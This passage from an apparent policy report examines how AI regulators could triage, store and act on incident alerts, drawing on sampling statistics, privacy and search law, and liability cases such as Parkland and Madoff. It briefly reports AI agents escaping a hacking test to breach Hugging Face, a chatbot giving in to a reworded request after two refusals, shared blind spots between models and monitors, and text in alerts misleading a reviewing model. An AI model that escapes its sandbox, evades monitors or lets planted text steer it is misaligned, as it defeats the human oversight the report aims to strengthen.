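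*q* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3 ÷ *n*

If a sample of 3,000 dismissed reports contains no true events, the 95% upper bound on the share of dismissals that are true events is about 0.1%. For a model that dismisses 1,000 reports a day, that allows up to one missed event a day, or 365 a year. One missed event a day would be about 1% of the true reports for the regulator in the worked example, which receives 81 a day, but half of them for an office that receives two.

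The check needs only three analysts, compared with more than 80 to read every dismissal. Between them, they would read 33 dismissals a day and reach a sample of 3,000 in about three months. The check would also have revealed the problem with dismissing Amazon's reports, since a random sample of 3,000 of those reports would have contained about 12 true ones.

The bound is a little optimistic because it assumes that readers recognise every true event. If they catch only 80% of them, finding none in a sample of 3,000 gives a bound of 0.125%. The bound also applies only to the sorting model and mix of reports that produced the sample, so the regulator has to start counting again after an update to that model or to a developer's monitor.

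This check is least reliable for rare, catastrophic reports. If the model dismisses one such report a year, a regulator who reads 33 dismissals a day has about a one in 30 chance of finding it, so a year of clean samples is little evidence that no such report was dismissed. Barrett and colleagues faced an extreme version of this problem. Their software had to go through 20.5 billion random pairs of drug reports to flag 100 as duplicates, so they could not build a test set by random sampling. Instead, they measured the share of duplicates it found among cases that national regulators had already confirmed. For drugs, that share ranged from 40% to 86% depending on whose cases they used.

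An AI regulator could likewise test its model on disguised versions of the Hugging Face breach, the visa applications and the false police tip to see whether it dismisses kinds of incident that people already know about. For unfamiliar kinds, it is safer to limit what the model may dismiss. If 50 of the 1,000 daily dismissals involve agents with access to model weights, laboratories or critical infrastructure, about four analysts could read all 50. The regulator should select these alerts by what the agent could reach, because the review is meant to check the model's own score.

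### Shared blind spots

The developer's monitor, itself an AI model, will already have flagged most reports that reach the regulator. If the regulator's model is similar, perhaps because the same company supplies both, it will tend to confirm the monitor's false alarms, as in the two-stage calculation, though it would seldom dismiss the monitor's true alerts.

The greater danger is that the model will dismiss reports from outsiders. A user, victim or whistleblower may describe something the monitor missed, and a model with the same blind spot is likely to rate it harmless too. *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) searches open sources for cases of AI systems covertly pursuing goals their developers did not intend. Such evidence is most valuable when no monitor raised an alert, so people should read outsiders' reports even if a model sorts everything else.

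Buying the model from another company may help less than expected. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 forecasting questions and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between their errors. These correlations overstate the overlap because each error is the gap between a forecast and the outcome, so two forecasters who answered 50% to every question would have a correlation of 1 without sharing any particular misconception.

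Adding more copies of one model helps very little. If *n* reviewers' errors have an average correlation of ρ, they are worth about

*n* ÷ [1 + (*n* − 1) × ρ]

independent reviewers. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) measured a correlation of 0.68 between copies of the same model, so ten copies were worth about 1.4 independent forecasters. As a group they were right 67.6% of the time, slightly less often than a single copy working alone. These results come from forecasting, and nobody knows whether the correlations are as high when models read agents' logs.

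A separate review seems better than asking a model to check itself. *Does Splitting a Triage Decision Across Agents Hide Bias* (2026) reports a simulation in which an AI agent that reviewed its own triage decisions objected to fewer than 1% of them, while a separate auditing agent objected to 7% to 62%, depending on the policy. The higher rates don't prove that the objections were right. The regulator could get a more independent check from evidence that needs no language model to interpret it, such as a network record showing whether an agent's traffic left its sandbox.

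Text inside an alert may also mislead the model that reads it, which is another reason not to let that model close reports alone.

### Staff who follow the ranking

Analysts may start to accept the model's ranking without reading the report properly. Grimon and Mills found little sign of this among social workers who used an algorithm's scores, but those workers discussed each case in a group, understood what went into the score and had information that the score left out. An analyst at an AI regulator may work alone and have only the same text as the model, so the finding is weak evidence that analysts would keep reading reports properly.

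Canada tries to keep visa officers from deferring to its triage system by hiding the system's analysis. According to *Is This Not Enough?*, officers see neither the triage rules nor the system's findings about an application. This protects their judgement, but it also prevents them from noticing errors in those findings. As a compromise, analysts triaging AI safety alerts could record their own assessment before seeing the model's output.

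The regulator can measure how much analysts defer to the model's ranking by hiding it on a random tenth of reports. If analysts dismiss 95% of low-ranked reports when they can see the ranking but only 80% when they can't, the ranking is influencing them. To find out whether it improves their decisions, the regulator would have to investigate some low-ranked reports from both groups.

Apart from the question of liability for wrong dismissals, the law may require a person to decide each case and give reasons. One official could approve 1,000 of the model's dismissals in a day by spending 30 seconds on each, but would hardly have their own reason for any of them. It would be more honest for a person to decide, with reasons, that a narrow category of alerts needs no follow-up, such as those from hacking tests that the developer had registered in advance. Software could then apply that decision.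 Where the law requires a separate decision on every alert, the regulator can use the model to rank and summarise alerts but will still have to pay staff to read them.

### Where the model runs and who pays for it

Some reports will contain working attacks or trade secrets. If the regulator sent them to a commercial model running on the supplier's computers, it could give one developer's confidential information to a competitor. It could instead run an openly available model on its own computers, or have a supplier install a model where the supplier cannot see the reports. An openly available model may be less capable, but the regulator can keep the same version for as long as it likes, so an unannounced update won't invalidate its sampling results.

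Independence is harder to arrange, because the companies that know how to build these tools are often the ones filing the reports. Amazon has a seat on NCMEC's board and gives the organisation millions of dollars in cloud credits. Amazon says its support in 2025 paid for improvements to how the CyberTipline triages and processes reports. Meta helped develop the system police forces use to receive and prioritise those reports.

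This has not stopped NCMEC from publicly criticizing its donors. It lists Amazon's AI service among the services whose reports mostly lacked the information needed to locate an offence, and says those from Amazon's service improved in early 2026. But replacing the computers its whole operation runs on would be harder than publishing criticism. An AI regulator that accepted a developer's model or cloud credits should keep its test cases and sampling results inaccessible to that developer, and should know how long switching to another supplier would take.

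## Privacy, trade secrets and hazardous content in alerts

Reports can leak in ways other than through a rival developer's software, so a regulator also has to decide how much of each alert to store. An analyst needs detail to tell a true alert from a false one, but that detail may include a customer's private questions or a working attack.

### What an alert may contain

| Content | Who is harmed if it gets out | What triage loses without it |
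|---|---|---|
| User's words | The user, who may have discussed illness, family or work | The difference between a plan, a novel and a homework question |
| User's identity | The user, above all if the alert is false | Links between one person's alerts, and anyone for the police to find |
| Other people's data | Patients, colleagues or customers who never used the AI system | Whom to warn if an agent has taken or deleted their records |
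| Model's reasoning | The developer, whose rivals could train models on it | Whether the agent misread its instructions or knowingly went around a limit |
| Unpatched vulnerabilities | Everyone who runs the software | Which companies are exposed, and whether the attack still works |
| Biological or chemical detail | The public | Whether the model's answer would really have helped |
| Trade secrets, such as how the monitor works | The developer, and the public if the secret shows how to evade the monitor | Whether this kind of alert is usually false |

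Personal data, trade secrets and hazardous content are hard to separate in an alert. A model's reasoning often repeats the user's words, which may include someone else's medical record. Deleting the name field does not remove a name that the user typed.

A user's name and the biological detail in a conversation also matter at different times. An analyst can usually judge how serious the conversation is without knowing who wrote it, and needs the name only if someone has to act. The biological detail matters from the start, but only to a specialist who can judge it.

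### The Stored Communications Act

In the United States, the Stored Communications Act of 1986 forbids companies that offer communications services to the public from disclosing the contents of customers' communications, with listed exceptions. Pfefferkorn (2026), in *Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models*, argues that this ban covers both a user's prompts and the model's replies, because courts have long treated what people type into search engines and web forms as contents. Federal investigators cited the Act when they sought a warrant for OpenAI's records, though Pfefferkorn concedes that they may have just reused a standard form.

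The most relevant exception for alerts covers emergencies. The U.S. Code (2010) lets a provider disclose the contents of communications to a government body if it believes in good faith that an emergency involving danger of death or serious physical injury requires disclosure without delay. A matching exception covers customer records, such as names. Both exceptions suit cases where a reviewer has read a conversation and believes that somebody is about to release a pathogen. An automatic feed is a poor fit because nobody at the developer has formed a belief about any particular alert. When fewer than one alert in 1,000 is true, nobody could reasonably believe that each one is an emergency.

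OpenAI has a person make this decision. Al-Sibai's *People Are Furious That OpenAI Is Reporting ChatGPT Conversations to Law Enforcement* quotes the company's statement that a small trained team reviews the conversations of users who seem to be planning to harm others. TechSpot reports that OpenAI disclosed data from more than 80 accounts in the second half of 2025, but has not said how often it reports users on its own initiative. The U.S. Code requires the Attorney General to tell Congress each year how many accounts the Justice Department has received emergency disclosures about. That count would not include disclosures to a state office.

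Congress wrote a separate exception to the federal disclosure ban for reports to NCMEC's CyberTipline. A compulsory feed of conversations to an AI regulator would probably need one too, and a state could not create it, because state law cannot override the federal ban. SB 53 largely avoids this conflict. Its 24-hour rule covers imminent risks of death or serious injury, so it is close to the federal emergency exception, and developers can describe other incidents without quoting anyone. Alerts from a developer's own tests, such as the one that led to the Hugging Face breach, usually contain no customer conversations.

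### When opening a report is a search

The Fourth Amendment bars unreasonable searches by the government and normally requires a warrant. Courts have not settled whether it protects conversations with chatbots. Under the third-party doctrine, people lose protection for information they voluntarily give to a company such as a bank. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and the Fourth Amendment* (May 2026) found no federal ruling on whether this doctrine applies to chatbot histories.

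A month later, the Supreme Court held by six votes to three in *Chatrie v. United States* that police conduct a search when they obtain a person's phone location from a technology company, according to WilmerHale's *The Fourth Amendment Moves to the Cloud* (2026). In her opinion, quoted in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), Justice Elena Kagan wrote that people do not give up their privacy "just by doing the ordinary things cellphone users do". Conversations can reveal far more than a location, so courts may well protect them too. The counterargument is that people choose what to type, whereas a phone records its location automatically.

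If the Amendment does apply, two older cases about automated scanning show what an analyst may open. In the Tenth Circuit's *United States v. Ackerman* (2016), AOL's filter recognised one of four images attached to an e-mail by its hash, a kind of digital fingerprint. AOL forwarded the e-mail to NCMEC, where an analyst opened it and all four images without a warrant. The court held that NCMEC counted as part of the government. Congress had required platforms to report to NCMEC alone and allowed it to hold images that would be illegal for anyone else to hold, and up to 75% of its budget was federal money. The court also held that the analyst had gone beyond what AOL had examined. In 2020, the Tenth Circuit allowed the evidence anyway because NCMEC had relied on the statute in good faith.

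Most bodies that receive AI reports are plainly government agencies, so the ruling matters more for proposals to use a charity or an industry body as a clearing house. The Fourth Amendment would still apply to such a body if Congress gave it powers like NCMEC's.

The other case, the Ninth Circuit's *United States v. Wilson* (2021), depended on whether anyone had viewed the files before the police did. Google's software matched four of Luke Wilson's e-mail attachments to images that its staff had viewed earlier. Nobody at Google or NCMEC opened Wilson's files, but a police officer opened them without a warrant. The court vacated Wilson's conviction because the officer had learned more than Google's report contained, and because an employee's earlier viewing of someone else's copy did not reduce Wilson's privacy interest in his own. The San Diego task force that handled the case now gets a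 warrant before opening files that nobody at the platform has viewed.

Courts disagree about whether an automated match can itself be a private search, which may allow the police to open the file. The Eleventh Circuit (2026) held in July that it can. The case note *CA11* lists the Fifth and Sixth Circuits as agreeing and the Second, Fourth and Ninth as disagreeing. According to ZwillGen, the Fourth Circuit held in a March 2026 case that users who accept a provider's scanning terms keep their protection against the government.

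Even the more permissive courts might treat an AI alert differently from a hash match. Police learn little by opening a file flagged by a hash match, because the match makes it almost certain what the file contains. But a monitor's score indicates only that a conversation resembles dangerous ones, so an officer who opens the transcript will learn a great deal.

Getting a warrant could also be difficult, because it requires probable cause, roughly a fair chance of finding evidence of a crime. The Second Circuit's *United States v. Maher* suggests that a hash match may be enough. Courts set no percentage, but the 7.5% precision of the reviewed reports in the worked example looks weak, and the raw alerts' 0.09% looks far too low. A regulator with a raw feed could hold thousands of transcripts that it may not open and cannot get a warrant for. The government has a much better case for reading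 a conversation that a reviewer at the developer has already read.

The usual penalty for an unlawful search is that prosecutors cannot use the evidence, which could make an attacker much harder to convict. This penalty would not stop an official who only wanted to prevent an attack, and the police may search without a warrant in a real emergency.

### Would a compulsory feed turn developers into agents of the state?

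A private company can also fall under the Fourth Amendment if it searches on the government's behalf. *Balancing Safety and Privacy* (de Mello Barreto, 2025) explains that courts have upheld platforms' duty to report child abuse images because it does not require them to look for any. In another case, the Ninth Circuit remarked that "mandated reporting is different than mandated searching". A compulsory alert feed would erase that difference because it would have to come with a duty to run monitors. Otherwise, a developer could switch off its monitor and have nothing to send.

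The leading case is *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989). Federal rules required railways to test some workers for drugs and allowed them to test others. As the Tenth Circuit recounts, the Supreme Court treated the railways as government agents even for the optional tests, because the government had encouraged, endorsed and participated in them. Ordinary regulation is not enough to make a private party a government agent, so bounty hunters who searched a house in Oklahoma were not state agents just because the state licensed the bail industry. A law that specified what developers must scan for, set the alarm threshold and had the results collected automatically would look much more like the railway rules.

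An agent of the state could still monitor legally, but the monitoring would have to be reasonable. The Supreme Court upheld the warrantless railway tests because they served safety, not prosecution. In *Ferguson v. City of Charleston* (2001), it rejected a hospital's drug tests of pregnant patients. The hospital had designed the tests with the police and passed them the results. Courts would therefore be more likely to uphold a feed to a safety institute than a feed to the police, provided that the institute could not hand over users' names without a warrant.

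Developers also have rights. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Supreme Court held that when police demand a hotel's guest register, the hotel must have a chance to object before a neutral decision-maker. A feed that transmits each alert immediately gives the developer no time to object.

De Mello Barreto uses the Bank Secrecy Act as a model. The Act makes banks keep records and report certain transactions, and the Supreme Court upheld it in 1974, partly because the government still needed legal process to obtain the records. A similar AI law could limit scanning to defined signs of catastrophic misuse, ban the bulk transfer of unflagged conversations and require deletion after a fixed period. De Mello Barreto also warns that developers could move models onto users' own devices, where they can't be monitored. EFF, a digital-rights group, argues that without privacy people would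 avoid using AI to learn or seek help. Either response would reduce the number of true alerts the regulator receives, as well as false ones.

These difficulties mostly concern customers. OpenAI's proposal for compulsory monitoring covers models in training and evaluation, where outside users' privacy is rarely at stake.

### European law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires a legal basis for sending personal data, even to a regulator. A statutory duty to report provides one. For a voluntary report, a developer can rely on its legitimate interests, which under the GDPR's preamble include telling the authorities about a possible crime in an individual case. The developer must send no more data than the purpose requires, and needs a further justification for sensitive data such as health information.

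A standing feed would be harder to defend. In *Privacy International* (2020), the EU's Court of Justice ruled that national law could not make telecoms companies send all their traffic and location data to intelligence agencies. A feed of flagged sessions is narrower, but the monitor has to read every session to produce it. In *SCHUFA* (2023), the same court held that a credit agency's score counted as an automated decision, which the GDPR restricts, if lenders relied heavily on it. If the police visited a user because of a monitor's score, the user could make a similar argument.

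Article 78 of the AI Act requires authorities that receive a report to protect trade secrets, ask only for data that is strictly necessary, keep it secure and delete it when they no longer need it. Article 55 applies the same protection to information that developers of the most capable models send the AI Office. Kodama and Chen note, however, that companies that have signed the Code of Practice must keep their own documentation for at least five years. The regulator can therefore delete its copies while the developer keeps the originals.

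### Public-records exemptions

Under SB 53, California's Public Records Act does not cover critical safety incident reports, developers' summaries of the risks of internal use, or reports from covered employees. The Office of Emergency Services may still pass incident reports to the governor, the legislature, other state agencies or the federal government, after considering the risks to trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety and national security. From 2027 it must also produce an annual summary with anonymised, aggregated information.

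The exemption covers only the documents it lists. The office might have to rely on more general exemptions if a developer sent it raw alerts or voluntarily told it about an event below the reporting threshold, such as the Hugging Face breach.

Voluntary reports to NIST are already in that position. The federal Freedom of Information Act has exemptions for trade secrets, confidential business information and personal privacy, but the agency must review each document to apply them. New York's law also protects trade secrets. In the EU, the Commission can refuse to release a document that would harm commercial interests or an investigation, unless there is an overriding public interest in disclosure. California's exemption for incident reports has no public-interest test.

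### One alert through five designs

Suppose a doctoral student writing a safety plan asks a chatbot how long a dangerous virus survives outside a laboratory and how to preserve it. The model refuses twice, then answers a reworded request. The student mentions a university, names a supervisor and pastes in a page of unpublished notes. The monitor raises an alert, and the developer's reviewer sends a report. A triage officer has to decide whether to call the police, ask for more information or close the case. The officer doesn't know that the user is a student writing a safety plan, or that the model's answer repeated a textbook.

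The first design is a notice without content. The officer sees only an alert number, the time, the category "biological" and a field showing that the model answered, much as in OpenAI's alerts to customers. The officer has to ask the developer what happened or guess. This protects the student's privacy completely and avoids most of the legal problems, but a notice about a real attacker could look identical.

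If alerts use pseudonyms, the officer reads the whole conversation under the label "User 4471" and sees that the same user triggered two other alerts that week. The label hides little if the text still names the university and the supervisor. Software could replace the university's name, but then the officer couldn't check whether the laboratory exists. Even trivial text can identify someone. The Congressional Research Service describes a 2025 warrant for OpenAI to identify an unknown user by a prompt about Sherlock Holmes meeting Q from *Star Trek*.

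Staged disclosure reveals more only when there is a reason to look:

| Stage | What opens it | What the officer sees |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Every report | Number, time, "biological", two refusals and one answer |
| 2 | The category and the answer put the report in a high tier | A reviewer's summary: the user claims to work at a university and asked how to preserve a virus |
| 3 | The summary leaves serious doubt | The conversation, with names replaced and the method removed |
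| 4 | A warrant or an emergency | The user's name and contact details |

Disclosing information in stages can greatly reduce the loss of privacy. Suppose each of the 1,081 daily reports in the worked example concerned a different user. Sending every transcript with a name attached would expose about 1,000 people a day over false alarms. If the checks before stage 3 passed 10% of the false reports and 90% of the true ones, the regulator would open about 173 conversations, 73 of them from true reports. If the check before stage 4 did equally well, the regulator would learn about 76 names, ten of them from false reports. It would also fail to identify the user in 15 of the 81 true cases.

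Precision would be 42% at stage 3 and 87% at stage 4, so the case for a warrant gets stronger as the request becomes more intrusive. These figures assume that the checks make independent errors, and they exclude quality control. If staff read a random 33 dismissed reports a day to look for mistakes, they have to open 33 conversations that nobody had a particular reason to suspect.

In an emergency, the officer must be able to go straight to stage 4 within minutes. The regulator could log every such jump and have someone outside the office review it the next day.

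Under the fourth design, an officer visits the developer's premises and views the full conversation on screen but takes no copy, so the regulator has no copy that could be stolen. But visits are too slow for an urgent alert, and the developer learns exactly what the government is looking at. The officer may still need a warrant even if the files stay in place, because the problem in *Wilson* was that an officer had viewed files. Visits suit periodic checks on how a developer reviews its alerts.

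The last design separates hazardous material from the rest of the alert. The triage officer reads the conversation with the hazardous method removed and marked as held by a specialist. A biologist with security clearance reads the missing passage on a computer with no network connection and replies in one line that the answer is in standard textbooks and gives no practical help. The officer closes the case without learning the student's name. The drawback is delay, because a regulator may have only one such specialist.

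Staged disclosure, with hazardous passages handled separately, looks like the best arrangement for routine work. But it relies heavily on the few facts available at stage 1. If the developer's software had labelled the request "general science", nobody at the regulator would have read any of it.

### The receiving body as a target

A regulator that kept every report would hold a collection of successful attacks on all the developers' systems, along with the names of people their monitors had flagged. No single developer has such a collection, and criminals and foreign intelligence services would both want it. In January 2024 intruders got into CISA's Chemical Security Assessment Tool, where chemical plants had filed their security plans. CISA found no evidence that the intruders had taken anything, but it had to warn the companies of a possible theft. The agency later leaked cloud keys, which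 is another reason not to assume that a government's computers are safer than a developer's.

Storing less data limits the damage from a theft. If the regulator in the worked example kept full transcripts for five years, a thief could take almost two million of them. Deleting them after 90 days would reduce that to about 97,000. Keeping only notices and fetching transcripts when needed would leave very few to steal.

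The regulator then depends on the developer to keep the transcripts intact. A hash can help here too, if the developer sends the transcript's hash with each notice. If the regulator later requests the transcript, it can compute the hash again to check that the text hasn't changed since the notice. This would not expose a developer that had edited the transcript before sending the notice.

### The case for publication

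Keeping alerts secret protects users' privacy, but it also shields the regulator from scrutiny, as the FDA's hidden reports on surgical staplers showed. Hoefer adds that evaluators, standards bodies and insurers could all use a shared record of what went wrong.

Hoefer also points out that more useful reports tend to be more sensitive, because a candid report explains which safeguards fell short and what engineers knew. Publishing it too early could help someone repeat the attack. Security researchers with a similar problem give a supplier time to fix a flaw, often 90 days, before describing it in public. A regulator could do the same with AI incidents and leave out anything that remains dangerous after the repair. In the virus example, other developers would benefit from knowing that a reworded request got past two refusals, but they would not need the student's words or the model's answer.

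Wei and Heim distinguish open reporting from confidential reporting, in which only the recipient knows who filed, and from anonymous reporting, in which nobody does. Confidential and anonymous reporting work well in aviation, which has thousands of pilots. But only a handful of companies build the most capable AI models, so readers would recognise the company behind an anonymised account of agents escaping from a hacking test to attack Hugging Face. Withholding the company's name in such a case leaves the public somewhat less informed and does little to protect the company. California's annual summary must still be anonymised and aggregated, and if the state receives only two or three reports in a year, other developers will learn almost nothing from the combined total.

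## What a regulator must do once it has been alerted

A regulator can leave a confidential report unread without anyone outside knowing. Suppose a developer reports on a Friday night that one of its agents has broken into a hospital's computers. The law could give the office that receives the report five separate duties: to read it, to assess its truth and seriousness, to act (for instance by ordering the developer to stop the agent), to warn the hospital, and to refer the matter to the police or CISA. If the office carried out only the first two, even correctly and within minutes, the hospital would be no better off than if the report had gone unread.

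### What the AI laws require

AI reporting laws place detailed duties on developers but few on the agencies that receive the reports. Under California's SB 53 (text from Counsel Stack, a legal research site), the Office of Emergency Services "shall review" reports from developers and "may review" those from the public. The statute doesn't define the review or set a deadline for it. The office may pass reports on but doesn't have to, and it has no duty to reply, act or warn anyone. The first of its yearly summaries is due on January 1, 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. The summaries cover only incidents that the office has reviewed, so a report that nobody opened would not appear in them.

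New York's RAISE Act uses the same two verbs, according to the State Senate's text and IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*. Both states therefore let officials ignore reports from members of the public. New York's office can at least make rules, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), so it could presumably set itself a deadline.

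New York and California can also let a developer comply with an equivalent federal standard instead of the state's own. The developer must still send New York a copy of each report, but California can accept a federal standard under which it receives no reports. California might then have very few reports that it must review. Illinois has no confirmed recipient for reports, so it is too early to say what any official there must do.

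The European Union requires more of its national regulators. From December 2027, under Article 73 of the AI Act, a regulator that receives a report about a high-risk system must take "appropriate measures" within seven days. It must also notify the Commission immediately, whether or not it has acted. If the risk is serious, the regulator can order a recall or make the company warn users. The AI Office may demand information, test a model or restrict its sale, but the Act does not oblige it to do any of this when a report arrives.

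The US federal practices of October 2026 are advice to developers, so they cannot require the three agencies to read what they receive. Hoefer lists the recommendations, which include tamper-resistant logs and stronger controls before a system resumes work. One of the three agencies, the NSA, has a duty to warn under a separate 2015 directive. With some exceptions, American intelligence agencies that learn of a credible and specific threat to kill, seriously injure or kidnap someone must warn the intended victim. The directive would cover a murder plot found in an AI agent's logs, but probably not an agent disabling a hospital's ventilators by mistake.

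### What Congress might add

Representative Nathaniel Moran introduced the *AI Incident Reporting Act* in the U.S. House of Representatives in June 2026. Under the bill, developers would report to the Secretary of Commerce when, for example, a model tried to evade human oversight, somebody stole its weights, or only luck had prevented a serious incident. The Secretary would have to inform ten congressional leaders within 48 hours of receiving a report that described an imminent or ongoing risk of serious harm.

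This duty is stronger than it looks because the 48 hours start on receipt, so Commerce would have to read and assess every report within two days to know which ones it must tell Congress about. The other provisions are weaker. If the risk is not imminent, Commerce does not have to tell Congress until the developer sends a supplementary report, and then it has 30 days to do so. Commerce "may" work with other agencies to analyse reports and act on them, but it does not have to, and nobody is required to warn the hospital.

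The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who would have the same duty to review developers' reports as in California. State attorneys general could also opt in to receive the reports. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office, a final order would require a written finding and expire after 90 days. Congress would receive every order, and the Secretary would have to justify an order if the developer asked for a hearing.

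Those are reasonable limits on a drastic power, but they apply only when the Secretary acts. An official who reads the same report but does nothing never has to write a finding or face a hearing, which makes inaction the easier choice.

| Law or bill | Read | Assess | Act | Warn those at risk | Pass on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, national regulators | Implied | Implied | Must, within 7 days | May make the company do it | Must tell the Commission |
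| California's SB 53 | Must for developers' reports, may for the public's | "Review", undefined | No duty | No duty | May |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | As in California | "Review", undefined | May | No duty | Must, to states that opt in |
| Moran's bill | Implied | Within 48 hours, in effect | May | No duty | Must tell Congress of urgent risks |

Other proposals also give regulators powers rather than duties. The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown after an incident. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the bill covers only incidents outside structured testing, although its sponsors introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach, which began in a test. Anthropic's draft bill would let the Department of Commerce halt a model only if it persuaded a federal judge,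 according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026).

*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) relays a report that Trahan is reworking the FRONTIER Act to expand incident reporting and may go ahead without Obernolte. Bills that have not passed lapse when this Congress ends in January 2027.

### The Parkland tips

On February 14, 2018, a former student killed 17 people and wounded 17 others at Marjory Stoneman Douglas High School in Parkland, Florida. The FBI had received two warnings about him. In September 2017 a man in Mississippi reported a comment on his YouTube channel from someone who said he would become a professional school shooter. The comment was posted under the gunman's real name, "nikolas cruz". Agents interviewed the man who had reported it but could not identify the writer, and closed the matter in October.

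On January 5, 2018, a woman close to Cruz called the FBI's national tip line. In a call of about 13 minutes, she described his guns, his wish to kill people and his disturbing posts, and said she feared he would go into a school and start shooting. The call-taker searched the FBI's records, found the YouTube tip and discussed the call with a supervisor. They closed the new tip without telling anyone else. Two days after the shooting, the FBI admitted that its procedures had required staff to treat the call as a potential threat to life and send the information to the Miami field office.

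The FBI had read both tips, but it failed to assess the call properly or pass it on, even though the call-taker had the earlier tip on screen. Survivors and victims' families sued, and in March 2022 the Justice Department agreed to pay $127.5 million to settle 40 cases, without admitting fault.

### The Madoff complaints

Bernard Madoff ran the largest known Ponzi scheme, in which he paid existing investors with money from new ones. When he confessed in December 2008, his customers' statements showed about $65 billion, most of which had never existed. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices American financial markets, had received six substantial complaints about his business since 1992 and had carried out three examinations and two investigations. The SEC's inspector general, David Kotz, published a detailed account of these inquiries in 2009.

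The best complaints came from Harry Markopolos, a financial analyst in Boston who had tried to reproduce Madoff's returns and concluded that they were impossible. He first went to the SEC in 2000. In 2005 he sent it a memo titled *The World's Largest Hedge Fund Is a Fraud*, which listed about 30 warning signs. By then two SEC offices had examined Madoff at the same time, and neither knew about the other until Madoff told the examiners.

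The memo led to an investigation in 2006, but the staff had little experience of Ponzi schemes and spent much of their effort on whether Madoff should register as an investment adviser. In May 2006 Madoff gave them his account number at the clearing house that should have been holding his customers' shares. He later told Kotz that he had expected them to check the account and catch him. The staff never checked it, and they closed the case in January 2008.

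The SEC read Markopolos's complaints, interviewed him and opened an investigation, so a deadline for reading complaints would not have helped. But nobody asked a third party whether Madoff's trades had happened, which would have settled the question. An AI regulator would make the same mistake if it accepted a developer's summary of a model's escape without checking the network records.

### Suing the government in the United States

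Madoff's investors also sued and got nothing. Like the Parkland families, they relied on the Federal Tort Claims Act, which lets people sue the federal government for its employees' negligence where a private person would be liable under state law. The Act has a discretionary-function exception. Under the Supreme Court's test in *Berkovitz v. United States* (1988), the exception protects a decision if it involved a real choice of a kind that policy considerations could affect. It does not apply if a rule specified exactly what the employee had to do.

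The Second Circuit dismissed a claim by Madoff's investors in 2013 because no rule specified how the SEC had to investigate him, though the judges made clear that they disliked the SEC's conduct. The Parkland families had a much stronger argument because the FBI had admitted that it didn't follow its own procedures, but their case ended in a settlement, which sets no precedent.

In 2015 a man killed nine people at a church in Charleston with a pistol that he should not have been able to buy. The Fourth Circuit held in 2019 that the discretionary function exception, which shields the federal government from lawsuits over its employees' policy judgments, did not protect the FBI's background check, because the examiner had failed to follow mandatory instructions. The government settled the resulting lawsuits for $88 million.

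The Constitution offers victims much less. In *DeShaney v. Winnebago County* (1989), a county had received repeated reports that a father was beating his small son. A social worker visited, recorded suspicious injuries and left the boy at home, where his father later beat him so badly that he suffered permanent brain damage. The Supreme Court held by six votes to three that the Constitution does not generally oblige the state to protect people from private violence. The state does have a duty to protect people in its custody, and many lower courts also recognise one where officials made the danger worse. Mandatory wording in a statute may not change the general rule. In *Castle Rock v. Gonzales* (2005), the Court held that a woman had no constitutional claim when police failed to enforce a restraining order, even though state law was worded as requiring them to.

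In many states, the public-duty doctrine also limits negligence claims. Under this doctrine, a duty to protect everyone is not a duty to any particular victim. In New York, a victim normally has to show that officials promised to help, knew that inaction could cause harm, dealt with the victim directly, and led the victim to rely on them. A hospital that never knew about the Friday night report could not show this.

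California has an exception that may matter for SB 53. A public body there is liable if it fails to carry out a mandatory duty designed to prevent the kind of injury that occurred, unless it made reasonable efforts. SB 53's phrase "shall review" sounds mandatory, but a victim would have to show that reading the report would have prevented the injury, and the law does not require the office to do anything after reading it.

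### Britain and the European Union

Joanna Michael called the emergency number from her home in Cardiff at 2:29 one morning in August 2009. She said her former partner had attacked her and was coming back to kill her. The call reached the neighbouring Gwent police, who graded it for immediate response. When Gwent passed the call on to the South Wales police, it left out the threat to kill, and South Wales lowered the priority to a response within an hour. Michael called again at 2:43 and screamed. Officers arrived eight minutes later and found her dead.

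In *Michael v Chief Constable of South Wales Police* (2015), the UK Supreme Court held by five votes to two that the police owed Ms Michael no duty of care in negligence. English law does not usually hold anyone liable for failing to prevent harm by a third party, and the majority saw no reason to treat the police differently. The main exception is for a body that takes responsibility for a particular person. In an earlier case, an ambulance service was liable because it had accepted a call and assured the caller that help was on its way.

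The court let a separate claim under human rights law proceed. In *Osman v United Kingdom* (1998), the European Court of Human Rights held that the state breaches the right to life if it knew, or ought to have known, of a real and immediate risk to an identified person's life and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent it. The Osman family lost because the police did not have enough evidence that the teacher stalking their son was about to kill.

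A risk can be "real" without being likely. In a 2012 case about a psychiatric patient, the UK Supreme Court accepted a 5% to 20% risk of suicide as real. The 7.5% precision of the reviewed reports in the worked example is not directly comparable, although it falls in that range, because it is the chance that an event was reportable. The chance that someone will die is usually far lower.

In the EU, the leading case on negligent supervision is *Peter Paul* (2004). Three people lost deposits when a German bank failed and blamed the banking regulator. Under German law, the regulator acted only in the public interest. The EU's Court of Justice held that EU banking rules required supervision but gave depositors no personal right to it, so Germany could bar the claims. The AI Act aims to protect health, safety and fundamental rights, and lets anyone complain to a national regulator, so a victim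 could argue that it does give individuals such a right. A claim against the AI Office would go to the EU's own courts, which also ask whether the rule that was broken gave the victim a right.

### Three mishandled alerts

The hospital's lawyers would want to know how the report was mishandled. Perhaps nobody opened it, an analyst misjudged it, or software dismissed it.

| Basis for a claim | Never opened | Opened and misjudged | Dismissed by software |
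|---|---|---|---|
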